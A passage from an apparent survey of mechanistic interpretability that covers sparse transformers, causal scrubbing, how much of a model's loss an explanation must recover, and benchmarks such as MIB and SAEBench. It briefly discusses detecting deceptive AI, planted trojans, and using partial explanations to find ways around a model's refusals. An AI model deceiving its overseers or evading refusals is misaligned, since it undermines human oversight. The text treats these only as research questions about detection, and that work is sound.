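Because large models are hard to interpret, some researchers worked on networks that are easier to read. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The team wrote 20 simple tasks by hand, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close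 a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

All three objections to toy work apply here. The models are small, the tasks are simple, and the team interpreted only three circuits, which it chose because they looked simple. Interpreting each one by hand took about a day. Even so, one circuit led to a surprising prediction.

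The task was to decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or, if the list was inside another list, two. In the circuit, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head leads the model to write two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues expected that the model would write only one closing bracket for a very long nested list, and it did. They could also make it write two for an ordinary list by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment before the list.

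The trick with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that what researchers learn from an artificially simple network can apply to a normal one. Predicting how a model will handle new inputs is also one of the things Casper wanted from an engineering tool. But the dense models, like the sparse ones, were far less capable than frontier models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to find recurring patterns in it that researchers could then look for in larger models. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description could capture, which is close to what Casper feared. A follow-up, *Individual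 Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many weights in these models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models. Some of what makes sparse models readable may therefore not carry over to dense ones.

Small networks also remain popular as exercises. In 2026, Bau Lab released a new one each month in *Mech Interp Puzzles* until a summer break, and planned to resume in September. One puzzle's network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and another's finds the largest number in a list. As in Casper's challenges, the solver does not choose the network, but here the lab states the task and the solver has to work out how the network does it.

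Explaining how a network does a task can be much harder than the task itself. Early in 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks studied longest output the position of the second-largest number in a list, a task a beginner could program in a few minutes. ARC tries to calculate from a network's weights how often it will be right, and to do so at least as efficiently as by testing it on random lists.

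ARC calculated that a network with ten parameters, which handles lists of two numbers, has an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. It also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and is right on 95.3% of lists of ten. ARC's researchers found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that do the same while leaving out one recent number. They used this idea to hand-build a network that scores 99%. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one, and they still cannot derive the 95.3% accuracy from the trained network's weights.

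Casper had assumed that a simple task makes the mechanism easy to guess. ARC found a method that works, but the trained network may well be using a different one. The result suggests that small models are a fairer test than Casper allowed, and that large ones will be harder to explain. ARC concludes that people who want to understand language models completely have neglected small networks, and that explaining models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain one with billions. Nanda's team could accept all of this and still not study such networks, because it no longer aims to understand models completely.

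## How much of a model's behaviour an explanation must account for

ARC wants to explain small networks completely. Nobody has come close to that with a language model, so researchers need to know how much of a model's behaviour their explanations cover and how much would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, who had complained in the comments on Segerie's post about poor coverage, came to think an explanation of a large model would need to cover about 99% of its behaviour. Neel Nanda thought an explanation that covered far less could be useful.

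### Loss recovered

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The less probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next, the higher the loss. To score an explanation of one component, such as an attention head, researchers measure the loss with the component intact, with the component ablated, and with a replacement that does only what the explanation describes. They then calculate the share of the component's contribution that survives:

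loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, rises to 3.40 when researchers ablate a head, and is 3.09 when they put the replacement in the head's place. The replacement removes 0.31 of the 0.40 increase, so the explanation recovers 77.5% of the loss.

The percentage depends on how the researchers ablate. If they had used a harsher ablation that raised the loss to 5.00, the same replacement would have scored 95.5%. The percentage also depends on how much the explanation rules out. A claim that everything in the head matters somehow would score 100%, because it gives researchers no grounds for removing anything.

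### Swapping what should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a single procedure to replace researchers' improvised tests. An explanation implies that certain parts of a network ignore certain facts about the input. If the explanation is correct, researchers can replace those parts' activations with activations from inputs that differ only in those facts, and the network should do its task as well as before.

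Redwood illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second number, and part D combines them, giving "yes" if either check succeeds. The third number and another part, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. With some numbers filled in, the test goes like this:

1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The answer is "yes".
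2. Start at the output and work backwards. If D carries only the answer, any other input with the answer "yes" can stand in for the original there, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. Take A's activation from any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and B's from any input whose second number is not, such as (1, 2, 6). Take C's from any input at all.
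4. Do the same with whatever feeds into A and B. A still receives the 9, for example, but its second and third numbers come from another random input.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and record the loss. Repeat many times and take the average.

The researchers make every permitted swap at once, so they get one score for the whole explanation. They use activations from real inputs because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero or an average value. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran into this problem with Casper's image network.

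Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets balances. The researchers had worked out which heads matter and what each one checks. Their explanation scored 88% when they added an account of how the network carries out one of the checks, 84% when they added an account of the other check instead, and 72% when they added both. Describing the mechanism in more detail required more swaps, which exposed more errors.

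The researchers also tested an explanation of induction heads, which many people regarded as a simple circuit. When a word appears for the second time, an induction head finds its first appearance and predicts whatever came next there. In a two-layer language model, this simple account recovered only 35% of the performance, even though they used text on which induction was likely to help. They raised the score to 86% by letting the head match three consecutive words instead of one and by allowing information to reach it along more routes. The improvement came partly from describing the mechanism better and probably also from ruling out fewer possibilities.

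A high score does not guarantee that an explanation is right. Redwood's researchers warned that the test cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also pass an explanation that leaves out the parts of a network that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply.

Low scores were also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he understood the scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he could not tell whether one that scored 20% or 50% was mostly right with some details missing or too incomplete to be useful. In January 2024 he added that these results had led his team to give up interpretability. He thought few others had adopted the test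 partly because it made their explanations look bad, in his view deservedly. Nanda had welcomed the method when it came out, but he worried that its standard for a circuit was too high.

### Induction heads and a head that suppresses copying

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue published on 1 December 2023, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Nanda argued about how much an explanation must account for. Greenblatt began by saying that current work was "very far from being useful" and explained little of how well models perform, though he thought the field was still a reasonable bet for some resources. Nanda agreed that the work was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. He hesitated to say "very far" because the future of a young field is so uncertain, but he allowed that he and Greenblatt might disagree only about wording.

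Nanda was encouraged that models contained any recognisable structure, such as induction heads, when they could have been a complete mess. Shlegeris replied that induction heads do not exist, at least in the sense of heads whose behaviour is well explained by induction. By his favourite measure, induction might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda thought this "crazy low" and asked what would happen if someone replaced such a head with a program that did only strict induction. Shlegeris guessed that the program would recover 10–20% of the loss, and Greenblatt said that this fitted Redwood's results. Their estimate is lower than the published 35%, perhaps because the published test used only text that favoured induction. The low figure shows that a component's name can leave out much of what the component does, but it does not refute Nanda, who had never claimed that the heads did only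 induction.

Nanda gave a better example, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a paper he had co-written about one attention head in GPT-2 Small. Earlier layers of the model tend to predict words that have already appeared, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head finds the earlier "love" and lowers the probability of repeating it, which makes "war" more likely. The same head had puzzled researchers in the study of how GPT-2 completes sentences with names, because it consistently lowered the probability of the right answer.

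McDougall and colleagues wanted to explain everything the head does on ordinary web text, which is much more ambitious than explaining one task. They deleted all of its activity except copy suppression, so that the head could respond only to the 5% of earlier words that the model predicted most strongly to come next, and could only make those words less likely. They then measured how far the model's predictions had moved from the original ones, and compared this with the shift from ablating the head's direct effect on the output. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of what the head does, and for 88.1% on the 1% of the text where the head mattered most.

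In the dialogue Nanda called this 77% of the loss, but the measure is stricter than loss recovered because it counts every change in the model's predictions, even those that leave the average loss unchanged. The explanation is also incomplete in a way the figure does not capture, since the researchers could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly. Nanda pointed out that the score fell to 30–40% when they computed the head's attention using only the information they thought it needed. Shlegeris said that 30–40% was not a complete explanation, and that the right standard might be "many nines of reliability" rather than anything above half.

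### The argument for 99%

Shlegeris also objected to these percentages because a model can greatly reduce its loss by learning basic syntax and common phrases. On a scale from an ablated model's loss to GPT-4's, GPT-2 Small is therefore already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could recover most of GPT-4's loss without accounting for anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2 Small.

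Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of the loss would predict text no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, although he said he should double-check the figure. If dangerous abilities appear only in the newest models, an explanation that recovers 90% may cover only behaviour that was never a threat. He concluded that an explanation of a large model would need to recover about 99%. This figure applies to an entire model, whereas the 77% was for a single head.

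In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. They then replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model as usual. This recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

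So the missing 1.8% corresponded to a tenfold difference in training, which supports Greenblatt's reasoning. We can apply the same calculation, very roughly, to an explanation that recovers 90%. If every tenfold cut in training lost another 1.8%, the missing 10% would equal more than five such cuts. This overestimates the number of cuts, because smaller models lose more with each one, but the model would still be far weaker than GPT-4.

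An explanation's score depends on the loss it is compared with, which is a reason not to treat 99% as a fixed threshold. Gao and colleagues got the ablated loss by setting all the activations at the layer to zero, and they warned that this raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation can score well. Greenblatt had in mind a milder comparison, with a simple model that guesses from the frequencies of words or pairs of words. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2 with the explanation in place, the explanation scores 98.2% when compared with an ablated loss of 13, but 96% when compared with a word-frequency model whose loss is 7.

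Gao and colleagues preferred to report the training compute needed to produce an equally good model. Greenblatt had proposed much the same measure in the dialogue. It is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how someone chose to break the model.

The 98.2% also measures a reconstruction, which is easier to produce than an explanation because nobody has to understand the SAE's 16 million features. Lucius Bushnaq argued, in a comment on the dialogue, that such features might not be the ones the model uses. He imagined a model that draws animals from about fifty variables, such as furriness and length of tail. An SAE trained on it might find a "giraffe" feature, although the layers that do the drawing don't use it. Another commenter replied that language models do a huge number of unrelated tasks and only about one at a time, so a dictionary of rarely active features suits them better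 than it suits Bushnaq's model. Either way, a person's descriptions of what each of GPT-4's features does would probably recover less than 98.2%.

### What the missing part contains

Nanda called Greenblatt's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 "a compelling point", but he didn't think explanations had to account for anywhere near 99% of a model's behaviour. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if they did, because he expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in strange ways.

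First, he doubted that GPT-4 is slightly better than GPT-3.5 at everything. He thought that most of the difference relevant to safety lies in a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong. He cited a study that found a similar pattern, though in much smaller models. If he is right, researchers could concentrate on those places and ignore much of the rest. But they could not use loss recovered to check their progress. A few crucial places barely affect an average over all text, so an explanation that scores 90% could include them and one that scores 99.5% could miss them. Greenblatt had made a similar point: a 90% explanation might well include abilities specific to GPT-4, but nobody could tell from the score.

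Shlegeris suggested an experiment to settle this. Researchers would choose a task that a large model can do and a small one can't, then look for an explanation that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage. Nanda found the question interesting but was not very hopeful, partly because factual knowledge is probably spread over many layers. Greenblatt expected the experiment to be far harder than any interpretability work so far.

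Nanda's second reply was that the test itself may cause some of the missing loss. Any ablation puts the model in a somewhat unnatural state. It can change the overall scale of the activations, for example, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other out. Shlegeris saw no reason to attribute the missing loss to the ablation when the explanation might be wrong.

*Copy Suppression* provides some evidence for Nanda's side. When the researchers ablated the heads that supply the right name in the GPT-2 task, later heads changed their behaviour and made up for part of the loss. The copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this repair, because they no longer had a confident prediction to suppress. So an ablation can mislead, but we don't know how much of the missing 23% or 60% this effect explains in any particular case. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of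 the model around the explanation, which might remove it. But a retrained model might also learn to make up for what the explanation had left out.

Nanda's third reply was that a partial account can be useful, since someone may need only the gist of a mechanism. He asked what the critics would think of an explanation that covered 20–60% of why a model refuses requests, if it also helped someone find a new way to get round the refusals. Greenblatt said he would be excited by that, provided the researchers seriously compared their approach with other methods. But he would give credit for the practical result, and would not treat the mediocre explanation itself as much evidence.

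Whether a partial account is enough depends on what somebody wants to show. To prove that a model is deceptive, researchers might need to find only one damning mechanism. To prove that it is not, they have to rule out deception in everything they haven't explained. Greenblatt thought the first might be much easier than the second. He doubted that even a complete explanation would do for the second, because a huge program can behave in unforeseen ways although each line of it makes sense. (He and Shlegeris also doubted that researchers could test this on model organisms, whose flaws may not resemble natural ones.)

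Nanda largely agreed where the goal was to rule out deception. He said that one plan, listing every feature in a model and confirming that none was deceptive, would probably require explaining something like 99.9% of the model's behaviour. At the end of the dialogue he singled out the argument for 99% as particularly interesting, but the participants had not reached agreement.

### Nanda gives up on guarantees

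In May 2025 Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once considered interpretability a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems, and perhaps the only one. He now expected neither interpretability nor tests of a model's outward behaviour to provide such safeguards for AI much more intelligent than people. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is different from accounting for 99.9% of a model's loss.

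Several of his reasons resemble the critics' arguments from 2023. The tools make errors and miss things. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long, messy tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but could not be sure. He also saw no way to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, and asked whether doing so would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He cautioned that he was predicting the future of a science that AI researchers might transform.

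A commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round the problem by running only that part and leaving out the remaining 0.1%, where any deception would have to be. Shlegeris agreed in principle, but said that the explanations he knew of covered only about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they addressed. This is lower than several published figures, including the 77% for copy suppression and the 86% for induction. He was presumably thinking of stricter explanations, since the score for copy suppression falls into his range once the explanation has to specify how the head decides where to look. Another participant worried that an SAE's reconstruction could carry information that nobody had understood, for instance in the exact strengths of its features.

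Nanda told Rob Wiblin that July, in an interview for 80,000 Hours, that he could not see a realistic world in which researchers understood enough to give "robust guarantees". In his view, nobody would be able to show that a model was safe by explaining so much of it that the unexplained part was too small to contain any deception. He didn't think any other method could provide a guarantee either, and compared the idea to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

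This is a concession to the critics on proving a model safe, but not on the value of partial explanations. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that the field would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He wanted to use it to test models before release, monitor them cheaply in use and investigate strange behaviour, none of which requires a full understanding. Greenblatt had accepted in 2023 that less ambitious uses might need much less than 99%, but he saw no particular reason why reverse-engineering would be the best method for them.

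## Missing benchmarks and misleading scores

If every team measures success in its own way, nobody can tell which methods work. Casper thought this was the normal state of interpretability research in early 2023. Researchers devised a new evaluation for each paper, so they could pick one that made their technique look good. Some scored a tool by the same loss they had trained it to minimise. As a rough check, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. He found only four, and judged that none tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. He made the same complaint about an earlier paper of his own.

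He wanted benchmarks built on useful tasks, and he proposed three kinds of test:

- Predicting how the model will behave on new inputs, for example by finding an input that makes it fail.
- Controlling the model by editing it, with the effect that the interpretation predicts.
- Replacing the model with a simpler system that someone has reverse-engineered from it.

Casper thought the list was complete, because a person can only work with a model's inputs, change the model or get rid of it. He and colleagues had just run a test of the first kind, in which people tried to identify planted trojans using nine tools and were right less than half the time on average.

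Few researchers disputed that the field needed better tests. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Casper and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent groups describe reverse engineering as three steps: breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and validating those hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, researchers have to improve either the hypothesis or the way they divided the network. The review discusses model organisms and benchmarks as means of validation.

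The review also defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This definition is very close to Casper's first two tests. But the review states that it may not reflect the views of any individual author, so co-authoring it is weak evidence that a researcher changed their mind. Jack Lindsey was a co-author, and in the same year he and his colleagues at Anthropic wrote that qualitative investigation was the best way to judge a method.

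### A common test for circuits

The most ambitious shared test is *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It has four tasks: completing sentences with the right name, the task on which Wang and colleagues had found their GPT-2 circuit; adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits; answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states; and answering multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The team chose the first two because researchers had studied them a great deal, and the other two because they had not.

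The benchmark covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Anyone can submit a method to its two public leaderboards, which rank submissions on test questions that entrants never see.

One leaderboard is for methods that find circuits. For each prompt there is a matching counterfactual prompt, usually with a different right answer, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. To test a circuit, the researchers give every component outside it the activation it would have had on the counterfactual prompt. They then measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one:

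faithfulness = (circuit's preference − ablated model's preference) ÷ (full model's preference − ablated model's preference)

Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", and this difference becomes −4 when every component takes its counterfactual value. A circuit with a difference of 2 points recovers 6 of the 8 points lost, so its faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness has the same form as loss recovered, but it covers one task instead of all text.

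A larger circuit usually does better, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then calculate two scores. The first is roughly the average faithfulness over all sizes, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The second is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its weaknesses. The two scores can differ widely because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. One method's circuits for the name task in Gemma 2, a small Google model, had an average faithfulness of 3.2, meaning they favored the right answer roughly three times as strongly as the full model did.

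On the distance measure, where 0 is best, circuits made of random connections scored about 0.7. The best method overall scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the name task, depending on the model, and 0.22 on the harder science questions. It uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, which is much faster than ablating the connections one by one. The slower method was not reliably better, scoring 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on another small model, Qwen 2.5. In a model the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, it identified the right connections less well than random guessing. They had run it on fewer examples to save time, but they also point out that the effects of removing single connections may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

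Some of the results depend on the scoring rules. Methods that select whole components did poorly, probably because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes the circuits look large. Methods that ablate with counterfactual activations did best, but the benchmark itself uses the same kind of ablation. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge both points.

### Making a model forget to carry the one

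The second leaderboard is for methods that find where a model represents a particular variable. To add 17 and 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down the 2 and carries the 1. If a model does the same, some part of its activations should represent whether to carry. A researcher can test a proposed location by running the model on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and copying that part of the activations into the run on 17 + 25. If the location is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

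This resembles Casper's second kind of test, since the researcher edits the model and predicts the result. But making a model add 17 and 25 incorrectly has no practical use, so an engineer would still want to see the method make a useful edit.

The team compared five ways of choosing what to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the activation space that make the swaps work as well as possible. A second method leaves the activations as they are and learns which of their ordinary dimensions to copy. Another does the same with principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and another with the features of an SAE that other researchers had already trained. The last simply copies all the activations at that point. These are the average scores across the layers of Gemma 2:

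| Variable | DAS | Ordinary dimensions | Principal components | SAE features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |
| Multiple choice: its position in the list | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's country | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| A city's language | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Carrying the one | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

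(The questions about cities come from an older benchmark, RAVEL, which the team added to this leaderboard.)

In every row, SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions, although researchers train SAEs because ordinary dimensions are hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features are not a better unit of analysis for variables already specified. This leaves open whether SAEs help people discover variables nobody thought to specify. DAS cannot do that, because researchers must specify the variable in advance.

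No method did well at finding the variable for carrying the one. Scores for Gemma were at chance level, and those for Llama showed only faint signs of success. The models may add numbers in some other way and have no such variable, or they may represent it in a form that none of these methods can detect. A low score on this leaderboard can therefore mean a bad method or a wrong hypothesis about the model.

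High scores can mislead too, as a competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop showed in November 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams competed on circuits. One did well by averaging the results of several existing methods, and another by discarding connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. There was no clear winner, because the ranking depended on which of two scores was used.

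The fourth team improved on DAS by adding a non-linear step. On Llama, the score for a city's country rose from 58 to 70, but the score for carrying the one did not improve. Arad and colleagues welcomed the gains but warned that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. The method may have learned to compute the country itself instead of finding it in the model. They asked for more controls to rule this out, which the leaderboard score cannot do.

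Only four teams entered the competition, which was meant to give researchers a common standard, and two of the organisers co-wrote one of the entries. Researchers now have a shared test for circuits, but the competition is little evidence that most of them use it.

### Does better reconstruction make a better SAE?

Researchers who design SAEs already commonly compared them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with the same number of features active. Researchers train SAEs to do this, so it is the kind of evaluation Casper had warned about. An SAE could also score perfectly even if nobody could learn anything from it. With an unlimited dictionary, it could have a separate entry for every possible set of activations and reconstruct each set perfectly with only one feature active.

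In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better reconstruction also perform better on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. These included reconstruction (measured by loss recovered), how well a language model could describe the features, how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a person's profession, and whether someone can use the features to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model without damaging its other knowledge.

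One measure tests for a fault called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a pig feature can activate fewer features by leaving its mammal feature off whenever the pig feature is on. The mammal feature then detects only mammals other than pigs. This helps the SAE meet its training objective, but it would mislead anyone who relied on the feature to detect all mammals.

Researchers who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would often have chosen the wrong one. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, a design that learns broad and narrow features at the same time. It reconstructed activations less well than the leading designs, but with 40 to 200 features active, it did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and single-feature detection. When the team increased dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000, reconstruction generally improved but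 absorption got worse, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design.

Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the eight measures into one score, because users' needs differ and any weighting would be arbitrary. They also acknowledged that the measures may not capture what researchers learn by studying features by hand. Some of the Matryoshka design's advantages disappeared on a much smaller model, perhaps because that model did not represent the test concepts well.

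### Testing the tests

A year later, Chanin, one of the benchmark's co-authors, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He reasoned that a good measure should give the same SAE nearly the same score every time, give higher scores as training proceeds, and give higher scores to SAEs that have found the right features. Nobody knows the right features of a language model, so he used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features.

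Two of the measures failed badly. Both involve ablating the SAE features most closely associated with a concept. In Spurious Correlation Removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are male, and then ablate the gender features to see whether the bias goes away. Chanin made a perfect SAE by giving it the true features, and 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained scored higher. When the test ablated 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to score lower. The other measure tests whether ablating the features for one class, such as a profession, damages only the classifier for that class. With ten features ablated, its scores had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE matched the true features. With 500 ablated, scores on both measures fell as the SAEs were trained.

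These are two of the five measures on which the Matryoshka design had won. The audit weakens that result but does not overturn it, because the other three wins do not depend on either measure. The bias test also tracked the true features fairly well when it ablated only ten, and the main comparisons in *SAEBench* used 20.

The audit also found that small improvements to SAEs are hard to measure. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each, changing only the random starting point. On several measures, each of the three rounds had a different winner, so someone who ran the comparison once would have published a winner chosen largely by luck. Only seven of 34 measures, counting variants, could reliably tell the four apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The measures agreed much better when the SAEs were very different.

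The most reliable alternative was a newer version of the test for detecting concepts, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin thinks other measures could improve in the same way, so the audit supports improving benchmarks rather than abandoning them.

### Seventy-one per cent of the variance

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) best illustrates how a good score can hide a failure. The researchers made up 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 of them at a time, at varying strengths. Some features were active in about one sample in 16, others in only one in 300,000. The researchers then trained four SAE designs on the sums, giving each the right dictionary size and number of active features.

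All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every sample, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. Learning a rare feature does little to improve an SAE's reconstructions, so an SAE can score well while missing most of the true features. This could matter for safety, because the features that researchers most want to find may be rare.

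Rarity is only part of the explanation. When the researchers made all the features equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One recovered three out of 3,200. The fourth design recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. A researcher who looked only at the reconstruction scores of the other three would not have known that they had failed.

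The team also trained SAEs on real language models while holding parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. If the usual measures detect real learning, these SAEs should do much worse than normal ones. The best of them came close to normal SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts about cities. The 0.03 gap in detecting concepts is about the smallest difference between two single runs of that test that Chanin considers reliable. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

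The strongest of these baselines was only partly random. Its dictionary directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free for learning, and the rest of the SAE could learn without this limit. When the researchers froze the dictionary completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. So the standard measures reflect some learning, but less than their high values suggest. The researchers call the results a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

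### Scores as targets and as evidence

Olah and Jermyn argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which quantities were worth measuring. The problems with *SAEBench* support their argument. Two of its measures looked sensible and passed peer review with the rest, but turned out to reward the wrong thing. Optimizing SAEs for those two scores could have made the SAEs worse.

Economists call this Goodhart's law: once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. Casper had used the same argument against judging tools by intuition or by their own training loss, and it applies to benchmarks too. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that proposing a benchmark means taking a position on what matters in the field. They included two unfamiliar tasks because researchers who keep studying the same ones may only get better at those. Chanin wants a benchmark that people can safely aim at, and complains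 that most current ones are too noisy. The two positions are compatible if researchers keep checking the benchmark, as Chanin did. Such checks need cases where someone knows the right answer, and planting a flaw in a model for others to find is attractive because it provides one.

A different objection is that a benchmark can reward the wrong kind of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about models by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

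- Association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. A probe can show this, but the model may not use those activations to decide.
- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect on the prompts tested, but not that researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of attack.
- Counterfactual: on a particular occasion when the model gave in to an attack, a certain change would have made it refuse. This is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe both outcomes of the same run.

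By this standard, researchers often claim too much. If a language model's description of an SAE feature predicts when the feature is active, that shows an association, not that the model being studied uses the feature for the concept described. A benchmark that scores SAEs on such descriptions therefore rewards them for associations, even if its users want features they can use to control a model. The swaps in *MIB* are interventions, so they provide stronger evidence, but they can test fewer things because someone has to specify each variable and write the counterfactual prompts.

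Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to say which other explanations would fit the same evidence. Even if a circuit scores almost perfectly on the name task, a different circuit might score as well, and the first circuit might fail on sentences of a different form.

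## Weak baselines: sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Benchmarks such as *MIB* and *SAEBench* mostly rank interpretability methods against one another, and engineers may not need even the best of them. Suppose a company wants to catch users who ask its chatbot for help with a crime. If a filter built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) catches 95% of them, but a linear probe that takes an afternoon to train catches 97%, the company has no reason to pay for the SAE filter, even though it works.

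Casper complained that researchers seldom compared their methods with simpler ones. Even after more than a year of intense work on SAEs, there was little evidence of whether they were useful in practice. In early 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues could name only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and two in which they had not (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*).

### Giving the rival a fair chance

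In a fair comparison, both methods learn from the same examples, get the same amount of tuning and have the same access to the model. Such comparisons are hard to arrange. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found many results that cannot be compared directly. One method, for instance, corrects answers that a distracting document has made wrong. It adjusts SAE features until the model gives the correct answer, which the researchers have supplied. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a method that is not given the answer.

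Differences in tuning can also skew a comparison, though less obviously. In a 2026 benchmark that the survey describes, researchers steered a Llama model to reply in a chosen language. An ordinary steering vector scored 84.5, and one made in the same way from SAE features scored 42.3. But the researchers applied the first vector at layer 20 and the second at layer 25, and they chose each layer from a different set of options. The first procedure is clearly better for a user, but some of the gap may come from the choice of layer rather than the SAE.

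Researchers also have to choose between methods without looking at their test scores. Someone who tries fifty SAE probes and reports the one with the best test score will probably beat a single ordinary probe by luck.

### Probes on 113 datasets

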